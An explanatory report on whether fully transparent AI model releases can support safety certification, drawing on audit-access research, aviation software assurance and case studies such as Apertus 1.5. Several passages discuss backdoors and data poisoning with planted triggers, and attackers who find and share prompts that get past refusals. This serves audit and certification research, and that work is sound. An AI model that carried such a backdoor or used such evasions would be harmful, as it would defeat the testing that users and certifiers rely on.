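# Training data access and the safety certification of AI models: what fully transparent releases have shown

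## The terms of the question and the argument to be tested

AI developers differ widely in how much they publish. The public can use most of the best-known models only through a website or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Other models are free to download, and a smaller group comes with its training text and the full procedure used to make it. Supporters of the fullest releases often claim that outsiders can audit such a model more thoroughly, and that an accountable body could therefore certify it as safe. This claim combines several ideas about data, training and evidence, which are easier to separate once one knows how developers make a language model.

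### How a language model is made

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The six models in the K2 Horizon family, which appeared in September 2026, have between 0.9 billion and 375 billion weights, according to MBZUAI (2026), the Abu Dhabi university that built them.

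Before training, developers collect a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet. They filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to include. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. It usually begins with random weights, and the training program then works through the text in batches. For each batch it measures how badly the current weights predict the tokens:

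L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the weights, the sum runs over all T tokens, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token x_t, given the tokens before it. L is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would raise or lower L, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. A large training run repeats this step many times.

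A model's weights are determined by the training text, the order in which the batches arrive, the settings of the run and the seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Nobody writes rules or facts into the weights by hand. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, and users normally receive the last one. The model card *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* explains that the makers of K2 Horizon also publish earlier checkpoints so that others can study how capabilities change during training.

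A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions, and it has had no training in refusing harmful requests. Developers train it to do both in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example instructions paired with good responses, including refusals. In preference training and reinforcement learning, people or other programs score the model's responses, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers also add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, with extra code, mathematics or long documents.

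Each stage uses material that a developer could publish. The table below follows the inventory in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Data | Training procedure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Collected texts, or a list of where to find them | Code for filtering, for removing duplicates and for removing test questions | None yet |
| Pretraining and midtraining | The final text collection and its mixture of sources | Training code, settings, order of the data, logs | Intermediate checkpoints and the base model |
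| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions with responses, safety examples | Fine-tuning code and settings | Further checkpoints |
| Preference training and reinforcement learning | Pairs of better and worse responses, practice tasks | Reward signals, code, settings | The finished model |

### Levels of openness

A closed model, such as Anthropic's current Claude models, is released without its weights, training data or training procedure. Outsiders send it prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), a connection to the developer's servers. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not its training data and procedure are public. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is open-weight, but its data and procedure are not public. A fully transparent model, such as the recent K2 Horizon, is released with its weights, all or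 most of its training data, and its training procedure. Every fully transparent model is therefore also open-weight.

Everyday use of the term "open source" blurs the difference. Meta calls its downloadable Llama models open source, though many people argue that they fail the strict definition, as Fortune (2025) noted. Developers who publish everything want to keep the distinction clear. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the Olmo models, insists that open weights are not enough and that true openness extends to data and code.

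Zingg and colleagues count data as open if the developer releases a large portion of it. They also accept a list of web addresses in place of the texts if others could largely rebuild the collection from it, although pages at those addresses can change or vanish. Where another model wrote part of the training text, they expect the developer to publish that text and explain how the model generated it. They require at least code and documentation for an open procedure, but find no consensus on whether it should also include settings, logs and intermediate checkpoints. A model can also be open in some respects and closed in others, as with Zyphra's Zamba2, which has open weights and data but a closed procedure, and Spain's ALIA, which has open weights and an open procedure but closed data.

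Researchers have recorded the openness of AI models in different ways. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, reported on a meeting of more than 40 scholars and practitioners convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. They name datasets, code and weights as the main things a developer can release, and they sort earlier proposals by whether they treat openness as a matter of degree, a score or a yes-or-no question. The European Open Source AI Index lists each item separately. Its entry for K2-Think-V2, a January 2026 model, has separate lines for the data of the base model, the data of the finished model, the weights of each, the training code and the documentation. The itemised record is more useful to an auditor because a single word such as "open" does not show which item is missing.

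### What an auditor can see

An audit is an independent examination of a model or its developer against stated questions or criteria. How much an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. The standard treatment of the subject is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). It reflects the situation at the start of 2024, when outside audits of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, relied on queries and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues feared that this practice would become the norm for regulation.

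They distinguish three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the system inputs and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights, watch the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer), compute gradients and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers the information around the model, such as the training data, source code, documentation, settings, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box, such as an interface that also reveals the probabilities behind each token.

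One argument against relying on queries alone is that a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. An auditor can therefore use a finite set of queries to prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access who wants to know whether a model changes its answers when users reveal that they are conservative or liberal can only collect sample answers and look for a slant. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the user's politics are recoverable from the model's internal activations. If they are not, that is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of sample answers. White-box access also allows auditors to search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail,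 and to train the model a little further to bring out harmful abilities that post-training had hidden but not removed.

Outside-the-box access differs in kind from other access because it concerns how the model was developed. Casper and colleagues give three uses for it. It helps auditors design better tests, since they can reuse the developer's code and target whatever the internal tests left out. It also offers clues to likely problems. For example, if the people who rated a model's responses were an unrepresentative group, the auditor knows which social biases to look for. Finally, it lets auditors trace a fault to its source. Their chief evidence for the value of data is that researchers who examined popular training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They add that auditors need data to investigate data poisoning, in which someone plants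 training examples to change a model's behaviour, and that developers who must document their choices may take fewer risks.

Even with data and documents, an auditor needs access to the model itself, because an auditor who had only the training data could not test it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited. It leaves open when an auditor needs more.

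Publication gives everyone some of this access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, and a fully transparent release adds much of the outside-the-box information, though internal test results and deployment details are public only if the developer chooses to include them. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer could also give selected auditors private access, through restricted interfaces, secure rooms on its own premises and confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign. The case for fully transparent models therefore has to rest on what *public* access makes possible, or on how rarely developers offer private access.

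### The claim and its model in software

The builders of fully transparent models argue mainly in terms of trust. Ai2 holds that "trust requires open evidence", and that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process behind a model as well as its outputs. Ai2 (2025) says its tool OlmoTrace searches a training collection of several trillion tokens while the user waits and displays the documents that contain text matching the model's answer. Smith, speaking for Ai2, told VentureBeat that because Olmo 3's training data is public, businesses can trust that the model took in nothing it should not have. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes a related promise from Ai2's announcement, that users can trace the model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions behind it.

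Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, put it more broadly, telling The National (2026) that progress depends on being able to examine the technology and "not simply access it through an API". Several developers also promise that outsiders can reproduce their work. Ai2 advertises that users of Olmo 3 can reproduce the entire training process, and Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* describes Marin, an open project at Stanford, as committed to complete reproducibility.

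In its strongest form, the argument is that a certifying body would have better evidence about a fully transparent model than about one whose origins are secret. Testing a closed model shows only how it behaved on the prompts the testers tried. With a fully transparent model, anyone can run the same tests and also study the weights, search the training data, read the code and compare the checkpoints. That gives auditors grounds for expecting good or bad behaviour on prompts nobody has tried. Independent groups can also check one another's findings without relying on the developer's word. The argument would appeal to a state that wants a government auditor to approve every model before its citizens can use it, since the auditor could inspect all the components directly.

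Much of the argument's appeal comes from open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Programmers write source code in a form people can read, and a compiler turns it into a program a machine can run. Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* gave the security argument its best-known form in the 1990s, claiming that with enough independent reviewers, someone will spot each fault. That person can then report or repair it. Many projects now also support reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published code and check whether the result matches the distributed program bit for bit.

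Defenders of open AI models appeal to this history. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a 2023 open letter, held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its more than 1,800 signatories included people at Ai2, Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised developers of all AI models to learn from the work of securing open-source software, which went through similar debates in the 1990s. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity, and that open models let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

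These advocates do not all want the same thing. The Linux Foundation argues for open weights and open tools, says little about training data, and concedes that openness alone does not guarantee trust. Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and for years a champion of open release, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

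In the comparison with software, a fully transparent model's data and training procedure are the source code, training is the compiler, and the weights are the finished program. Basdevant and colleagues left open whether a dataset should count as a model's source code. Zingg and colleagues dispute the whole analogy when it is applied to security and trustworthiness.

### Five premises

The route from "everything is public" to "this model can be certified as safe" passes through five premises.

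1. The disclosure is complete. The developer has published the data from every stage, including text that other models wrote, and every part of the procedure that could have affected the result. This asks for more than the label does, since a model can count as fully transparent with some of its data missing.

2. The published record is what really produced the weights. A developer might upload the wrong version of a dataset by mistake, or leave something out on purpose. In software, a reproducible build would expose the difference.

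3. The record can be examined. Auditors with realistic amounts of time, money and skill can find what matters for safety in it, whether that is a body of hazardous text or a handful of planted examples.

4. What the record contains predicts behaviour. From the data and the procedure, auditors can work out how the model will act, including in situations that nobody has tested. Without this premise, a search of the data yields facts about the data and none about the model.

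5. This evidence, together with tests, meets the standard that a certificate sets. A certificate is a formal statement by an accountable body that a defined object meets a defined standard, so this premise depends on the standard as much as on the evidence.

The premises depend on one another. If the second is false, even the most careful search of the data describes a different model, which the developer may never have trained. If the third is false, even a perfect record is only a very large archive. Each premise can also hold to a greater or lesser degree, and a narrow certificate depends on them less than a broad one. A statement that a text collection excludes a certain kind of material does not depend on the fourth premise, while a statement that the model will not help someone build a weapon may depend on it heavily. Tests of the finished model require none of the first four premises,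 because an auditor can run such tests on any model that answers queries. Those four premises are needed to support whatever the public record adds to the tests.

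## What a safety certificate has to establish

Whether published data and procedures can support a certificate depends on what the certificate states. Regulators have certified aircraft for decades, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the core of the practice as scrutinising an argument that evidence about a system justifies certain claims about its safety. Some of that evidence concerns the product, such as test results, and the rest concerns how people built it, such as the standards the programmers followed. For a language model, the weights and answers are evidence about the product, while the training data and procedure are mostly evidence about how the developer made it.

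### The parts of a certificate

The phrase "certified as safe" leaves out most of what a user would need to know. A usable certificate has seven parts, shown in the table below with an invented example.

| Part | Question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What did the certifier examine? | One checkpoint |
| Property | What does the certifier vouch for? | The model does not give working instructions for making explosives |
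| Standard | What counts as having the property? | Fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests of a specified kind |
| Evidence | What supports the claim? | Test results and a search of the training data |
| Certifier | Who answers for the statement? | An accredited company independent of the developer |
| Period | How long does the statement hold? | One year |
| Grounds for withdrawal | What would end it early? | A change to the weights, false records, or a serious failure that the tests missed |

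The choice of what to certify matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download. A checkpoint is easy to identify, because a short code computed from the file changes if even one weight does. But one company may put that checkpoint in a customer-service assistant with strict filters, while another may let it run commands on a computer. A certifier could instead examine a finished product with its filters, instructions and tools, although the certificate would not cover other products built on the same weights.

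Aviation regulators certify finished products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certifies complete aircraft and engines, never software by itself. According to Rushby, regulators have learned from experience that many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact. In one incident, false signals from the thrust reversers caused the slats on the front edges of the wings to retract during take-off.

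A certificate also needs an end date and grounds for withdrawal, because software changes. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, stress that a reliability figure from testing applies only to the tested version, on the same hardware and under the same pattern of use. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that modifies approved software analyses the effects of the change and then repeats the verification found to be necessary. This is harder with a language model, because a few more hours of training can alter every weight slightly, and the developer has no simple way to tell which earlier test results are still valid.

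### Evaluations, audits and safety cases

An evaluation is a measurement, such as sending a model 3,212 harmful requests and counting how many it answers. The testers don't have to decide whether the count is acceptable, but an auditor has to judge whether what they examine meets stated criteria. For example, the certification firm Schellman audited Amazon's cloud business, AWS, by checking its management of AI work against an international standard.

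A safety case is a type of assurance case, which Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, describes as a structured argument grounded on evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains a safety case for the machine-learning part of a system that makes a car brake for pedestrians. The developer normally writes the safety case, and the certifier decides whether to accept it.

Instead of requiring a safety case, many industries have a committee decide in advance which documents, reviews and tests developers must supply. Rushby (2011) credits such standards with carrying the experience of a whole industry and setting a solid minimum. But they change slowly, and a standard may fit a particular system badly without anyone noticing, because nobody wrote down why the required evidence should be enough. A safety case has to give those reasons, so it suits new kinds of system better. However,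 after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

Companies can already obtain one kind of AI certificate, under the 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the rules and responsibilities by which it develops, buys and uses AI. It does not specify how to build a model or which algorithm to use, according to ISO QSL (2026), a company in the certification business. The organisation can be as small as one department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

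The certificate that Schellman issued to AWS covers only the company's AI management process for a listed set of services, and AWS tells its customers that they do not become certified by association. An accreditation board has accredited Schellman itself. According to a summary by iTeh Standards, which sells standards, the newer ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for all bodies that issue these certificates. BSI, another certifier, cautions that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. The standard also does not guarantee how a model will behave. A developer whose management met the standard could hold a valid certificate while keeping its training data secret and releasing a model that answers dangerous requests.

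### What tests alone can establish

A certifier who wants to vouch for behaviour will start with tests. Suppose a model fails on a randomly chosen prompt with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,212 prompts without a failure, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 0.09%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A model at the bound would still fail about 930 times in a million similar requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about 3 million prompts without a failure.

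Safety engineers use the same arithmetic. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from an annex to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. At the standard's most demanding level, a system that acts only when called upon must handle 300,000 demands without failure for 95% confidence, or 460,000 for 99%.

Developers can run a language model millions of times, so judging the answers may be a bigger obstacle than the number of prompts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that the trustworthiness of the test equipment and of the method for telling right results from wrong ones now matters more. If an automatic grader catches only half of a model's failures, 3 million clean prompts support a bound on the failure rate of two in a million instead of one in a million.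 If the grader always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

The bound also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes this a condition of any prediction from testing, and notes that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another. People who want to misuse a model do not pick prompts at random. If one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's refusals, a random test of 3 million prompts has about a 74% chance of finding none. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and share it, so the model's failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100%.

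Faults with a rare trigger cause a similar problem. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours of perfect operation by the end of 28 February 2020, then a failure the next day. They also note that Microsoft Excel 97 contained a hidden flight simulator, which opened only after a long and exact series of keystrokes and clicks. Testers working on ordinary spreadsheets would have had almost no chance of finding it. Random testing could likewise miss a backdoor in a language model, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. The training data might help testers find it, since the published collection may still contain the examples that taught the model its trigger.

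### The same problem in critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the classic statement of the limits of testing. It considers an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

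Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year by asking what an observer should believe after a perfect test. Take an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will survive a further t hours is then:

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. It must run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. Someone who needs a million hours but can test for only a thousand must, before the test begins, already be almost convinced that the program will last a million.

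Such a belief needs support from something other than the test, and evidence about data and procedure could provide it. Littlewood and Strigini examined one possible source of support, a development method with a good record. If n earlier products of the method all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes it is 90%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Even that figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In their analysis, combining a good record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically.

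Aviation regulators responded to this difficulty by assessing how software is developed instead of requiring a measured failure rate. Their main software guideline, DO-178, sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the software. The 1992 version, DO-178B, sets 66 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and 28 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. People outside the development team carry out some of the checks. The current version, DO-178C, warns that meeting the objectives for one of these levels of severity does not establish a failure rate for the software.

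Traceability is central to the method. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the highest level, they write the tests from the requirements and measure which branches of the code those tests run. If the tests never run a branch, either the requirements lack detail or the program contains code that no requirement calls for. Engineers can therefore find unintended functions without guessing what would trigger them.

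Rushby's 2011 paper sets out a theory of why such work should make failures rarer. The theory calls software "perfect" if it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Then:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for tests showing that its probability of failure is below about one in a thousand. Aviation regulators in effect assume that any imperfection would cause a failure, and rely on good process to make the probability of imperfection very small.

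It is uncertain how much good process reduces the chance that software is imperfect. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, sums up the attitude behind process standards as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". He wrote that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, but several incidents made him suspect a true failure rate of around one in 10 million hours, or worse. After allowing for the heavy testing that aircraft undergo, he estimated that the top level of DO-178B may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was still "little hard evidence" that recommended practices reduce this chance, and that users of IEC 61508 could not agree what compliance with it implied.

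The evidence is also hard to gather. Rushby (2014) explains in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that critical software has so few faults and failures that researchers cannot compare standards by counting them. The faults found in service tend to be in the requirements, and careful coding does not fix those. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong.

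Developers of language models would find this approach hard to copy. They cannot link a requirement such as "refuse to help with explosives" to particular weights as an engineer links a requirement to lines of code. It is also unreasonable to think that a large model might be perfect across everything its users could ask. If the first factor in the formula is 1, process evidence can help only by lowering the second, and there is no agreed method for estimating by how much. The approach is more promising for a narrow property. A model could conceivably have no backdoor of a certain type, and a complete record of its training could increase confidence that it has none.

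### How assurance methods treat training data

Engineers who build machine learning into cars and aircraft already have to deal with behaviour that nobody wrote by hand. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes one of their methods, from the University of York. AMLAS combines a six-stage development process with reusable patterns for safety cases. Developers define the component's role in the larger system, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* counts 34 pieces of evidence that they produce in the process.

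AMLAS sets requirements for the dataset itself under four headings: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a pedestrian detector, relevant pictures are ones that a camera on a car might take. A complete set covers the distances, lighting and weather that the car will encounter. Accurate labels mark the pedestrians correctly, and a balanced set does not, for example, contain hundreds of adults for each child. Developers also keep separate data for verification so that they do not test the model on examples used to develop it.

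The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) moves much of the assurance effort to the data and the learning process, because engineers cannot trace requirements into a trained network. It calls this approach "learning assurance". Applicants define an operational design domain, which is the conditions in which the component is supposed to work. They must then show that their data are complete and representative for that domain, and that the trained model performs well on new cases within it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning that assists a human.

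Both methods depend on a defined domain, because a dataset can only be complete or representative relative to a particular set of conditions. An assessor of a pedestrian detector can list the kinds of weather and count the pictures of each. Users of a general-purpose language model may ask for tax advice, a poem or a chemical synthesis. The developer does not know in advance which, so an assessor has no list of conditions to count against, and the web pages in a pretraining collection are not a sample of such requests.

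The idea of an accurate label does not carry over well either. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* notes that AMLAS is meant for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers and stops learning before it goes into use. In pretraining, the label is only the next token of a text, and an accurate chemistry article can still teach a model something dangerous. Supervised fine-tuning examples, with their approved responses, are closer to what AMLAS expects, but nobody can list all the harmful requests people will invent. A company that builds a product for one narrow task on top of a general model could define the product's domain, but the certificate would then cover only the product, not the underlying model.

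### What data and procedure would have to supply

For a general-purpose model, evidence from the training data and procedure would have to provide the following to add to what tests already show.

1. **A traceable identity.** The certifier needs a record that links the certified checkpoint to exact versions of the data and code, and to the tests that this checkpoint passed.

2. **A substitute for the missing domain.** The developer has to state which uses and which kinds of harm the evidence covers, and show that the training examples bear on them.

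3. **Evidence about rare and hidden behaviour.** A search of the data should be able to find material that random prompts would miss, such as planted triggers, and the certifier needs to know how often such a search fails.

4. **A measured link to behaviour.** Someone has to show, across several models, how reliably a feature of the data or procedure goes with a feature of the finished model, including when developers repeat the training with a different seed.

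5. **Grounds that hold against attackers.** The evidence has to support the claimed property when people search for failures deliberately, and, for an open-weight model, when they train it further.

6. **Limits on change.** The certifier has to know which alterations to the data, procedure or weights would make the evidence out of date.

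## What fully transparent releases disclose and what they leave out

A certifier who relies on a model's public record needs that record to be complete. In a survey current to October 2026, Zingg and colleagues list 13 model families as fully transparent but add a footnote about missing training data for three of them. Apertus, a Swiss model without such a footnote, was trained partly on text generated by other models whose own training data is secret. How much an auditor can learn varies between releases, and sometimes between training stages.

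### The main releases

Fully transparent releases began as research projects. In 2022 BigScience, an international workshop of volunteer researchers, released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, along with a large part of its training text. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a series of models of different sizes trained on a public text collection called the Pile. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model so that researchers could study how it changed during training.

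BLOOM and Pythia are base models, so their records cover only pretraining. Newer releases also have to account for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In *Olmo 3*, its November 2025 announcement of a model family whose largest models have 32 billion weights, Ai2 promises access to every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency. In December it released Olmo 3.1. To make the new reasoning model, Ai2 ran the earlier model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on the same practice tasks. An auditor who had only the list of datasets could not have told the two models apart, although the newer one scored more than four points higher on several tests and more than 20 points higher on one.

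Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Version 1.0 was released in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which trained both models further and added image and audio input. Other current examples are Stanford's open project Marin, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

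K2 Horizon is the newest and largest of these releases. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released the six K2 Horizon models on 3 September 2026. Eric Xing told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, and that he wants it to be a reference point for open releases. This list comes from the developer, and the European Open Source AI Index, which checks such claims item by item, last updated its data a week before the release.

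In the table below, a dash marks an item that Zingg and colleagues do not record for a model they class as fully transparent.

| Release | Weights | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Code | Checkpoints | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Yes | A large part | None used | Yes | Yes | Part of the text collection is not public |
| Pythia (2023) | Yes | Yes, at release | None used | Yes | 154 per model | A collection of books in the data later went offline |
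| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None noted by Zingg and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.0 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many stages | None noted for these items by the European Open Source AI Index |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Yes, after accepting a usage policy | Full list of datasets, some holding only links to images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some answers come from models with secret training data |
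| Marin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | None noted by Zingg and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | Nearly all | Nearly all | Yes | – | A small fraction of the data is not public |
| Nemotron 3 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some data |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | Yes | Yes, according to its developer | Yes, according to its developer | Yes | Yes | No entry yet in the European Open Source AI Index |

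### Missing and moving data

If a developer publishes only the web addresses of its training data, to save storage or avoid legal trouble, an auditor who follows them a year later may find different text. The books in RedPajama, an open text collection, are no longer publicly available, and a set of Finnish news articles now has a different licence. Zingg and colleagues class the Finnish model Poro 34B as fully transparent, but they note that some of its datasets are closed to the public and others have lost their licence. A developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, which lets auditors detect that a text has changed but not recover the original.

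Other data was never public. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 partly on material that it may use for training but not redistribute. Zingg and colleagues observe that some developers now publish most of their data instead of all of it, so that they can train on proprietary material whose owners would not let them publish it. Even a small missing part can matter for safety. An attacker may need only a few planted documents to create a backdoor, so a certifier cannot rule one out just by having seen 99% of the data.

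Even public data may have an unclear history. In *How to assess openness of training data*, Dick Blankvoort, who writes for the European index, warns against taking a dataset's licence at face value, because models often train on openly licensed datasets that still contain copyrighted material. He also points to models built on top of other models. A developer may publish the examples used in the last round of fine-tuning and call the result fully open, while the data from earlier rounds remains unknown.

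The hardest gap to close comes from text generated by other models. According to Zingg and colleagues, NVIDIA's post-training data for mathematics and coding consists largely of such text. NVIDIA can publish all of it, but the text reflects the behavior of the model that generated it, such as which requests it refuses, and people outside that model's developer may not know how training produced that behavior.

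### Apertus 1.5 and one of its datasets

Apertus 1.5 has unusually detailed documentation. The project publishes a technical report, its code, a list of datasets with their versions and licences, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form required by European Union law.

An auditor can check some of these documents against each other. In the form, the Institute reports 17 trillion tokens of training text. Xu and colleagues report 15 trillion tokens for version 1.0 and, for the smaller model, about 2.4 trillion more tokens of text in the three main stages that followed, which agrees with the form. But the Institute entered "N/A" under "model dependencies", even though version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.0.

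The form lists MINT-1T, a very large collection of documents containing both text and images, among the image datasets. The entry links to the collection and gives its licence as CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse with attribution. A note adds that the Institute removed personal information and applied websites' opt-outs.

According to the technical report, the raw copy took up about 700 terabytes, so the team compressed it early and filtered it in stages. One filter used robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner can tell automated programs to stay away. The web portion of MINT-1T includes each page's address, so the team could check the addresses against an existing database of robots.txt files.

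The team used the database to remove only the pages whose owners were known to object, about 2% of MINT-1T. A stricter rule, keeping only pages from websites that appear in the database, would have discarded about 96%. For well over 90% of the material it kept, the team therefore had no record of whether the owner had objected. The Institute explains the rule in its form, but a reader who saw only the words "robots.txt filtering" could easily assume that someone had checked every site.

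The next step is to trace the data to individual web pages, which their owners may have since changed or deleted. Some other image datasets can't be traced that far because they record only the server that hosts a picture or the name of another dataset. The team notes that it had no technical means of applying opt-outs in these cases.

There is also little information about harmful images. The Institute ran a classifier over its text to remove toxic documents. For images and sound, Xu and colleagues mostly relied on the filtering each dataset's publishers had done. To protect the supercomputing centre's network, they screened the addresses from which they downloaded images, but they stress that this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. An auditor checking for such content would have to examine the images or each publisher's methods.

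The Institute's stated policy excludes "share-alike" material, which anyone who adapts it must release under the same licence. Yet the form lists People's Speech, a collection of recordings, under both a share-alike licence and an ordinary one. The Institute explains that it used only the permitted parts of two other mixed collections, but the form has no such note for People's Speech. Xu and colleagues state that they excluded share-alike material throughout, so the form may just be missing that note. Readers can check this in their spreadsheet of final decisions.

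### What happened during training

A list of datasets shows what developers planned to use, which can differ from what the model was trained on. The Apertus team had to abandon its first attempt at version 1.5 of the smaller model and start again, after the model's results on text got worse and did not recover. The training data was spread over several team members' personal storage folders, with no master list, and the program that started the run found only some of it. High-quality English web text, mathematics and code were all missing. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was also too high.

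Xu and colleagues report several other accidents. The computing centre's automatic clean-up deleted part of the prepared data midway through the project, and the team rebuilt it with its own scripts. A faulty program removed a whole dataset from the mixture because one sample looked like a test question, but the team noticed the error in time. Near the end of the larger model's main training, some datasets ran out and the mixture drifted from the published proportions. The report's percentages for that stage are therefore the ones the team intended, and only approximate what the model received.

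The team also found faults in data from other sources. One collection of images had captions written by a model, and some captions still contained fragments of that model's instructions. The Apertus base model occasionally repeated those instructions when given an unrelated picture. Automatic checks of the dataset had missed the problem, and people noticed it only when they looked at the model's output.

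Outsiders know about these events because the team chose to describe them. A project that had the same accidents but reported fewer of them would look better run. This weakens any certificate that rewards developers for a clean record, and suggests that the certifier should ask for the logs of failed runs as well as the successful one.

### Who wrote the examples

The project has published the final fine-tuning mixture for Apertus 1.5, which contains about 3.7 million text examples. Some of the worked reasoning in it comes from four models that the team ran itself: Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7. The weights of all four are public, but Zingg and colleagues class the Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families as closed in both data and procedure.

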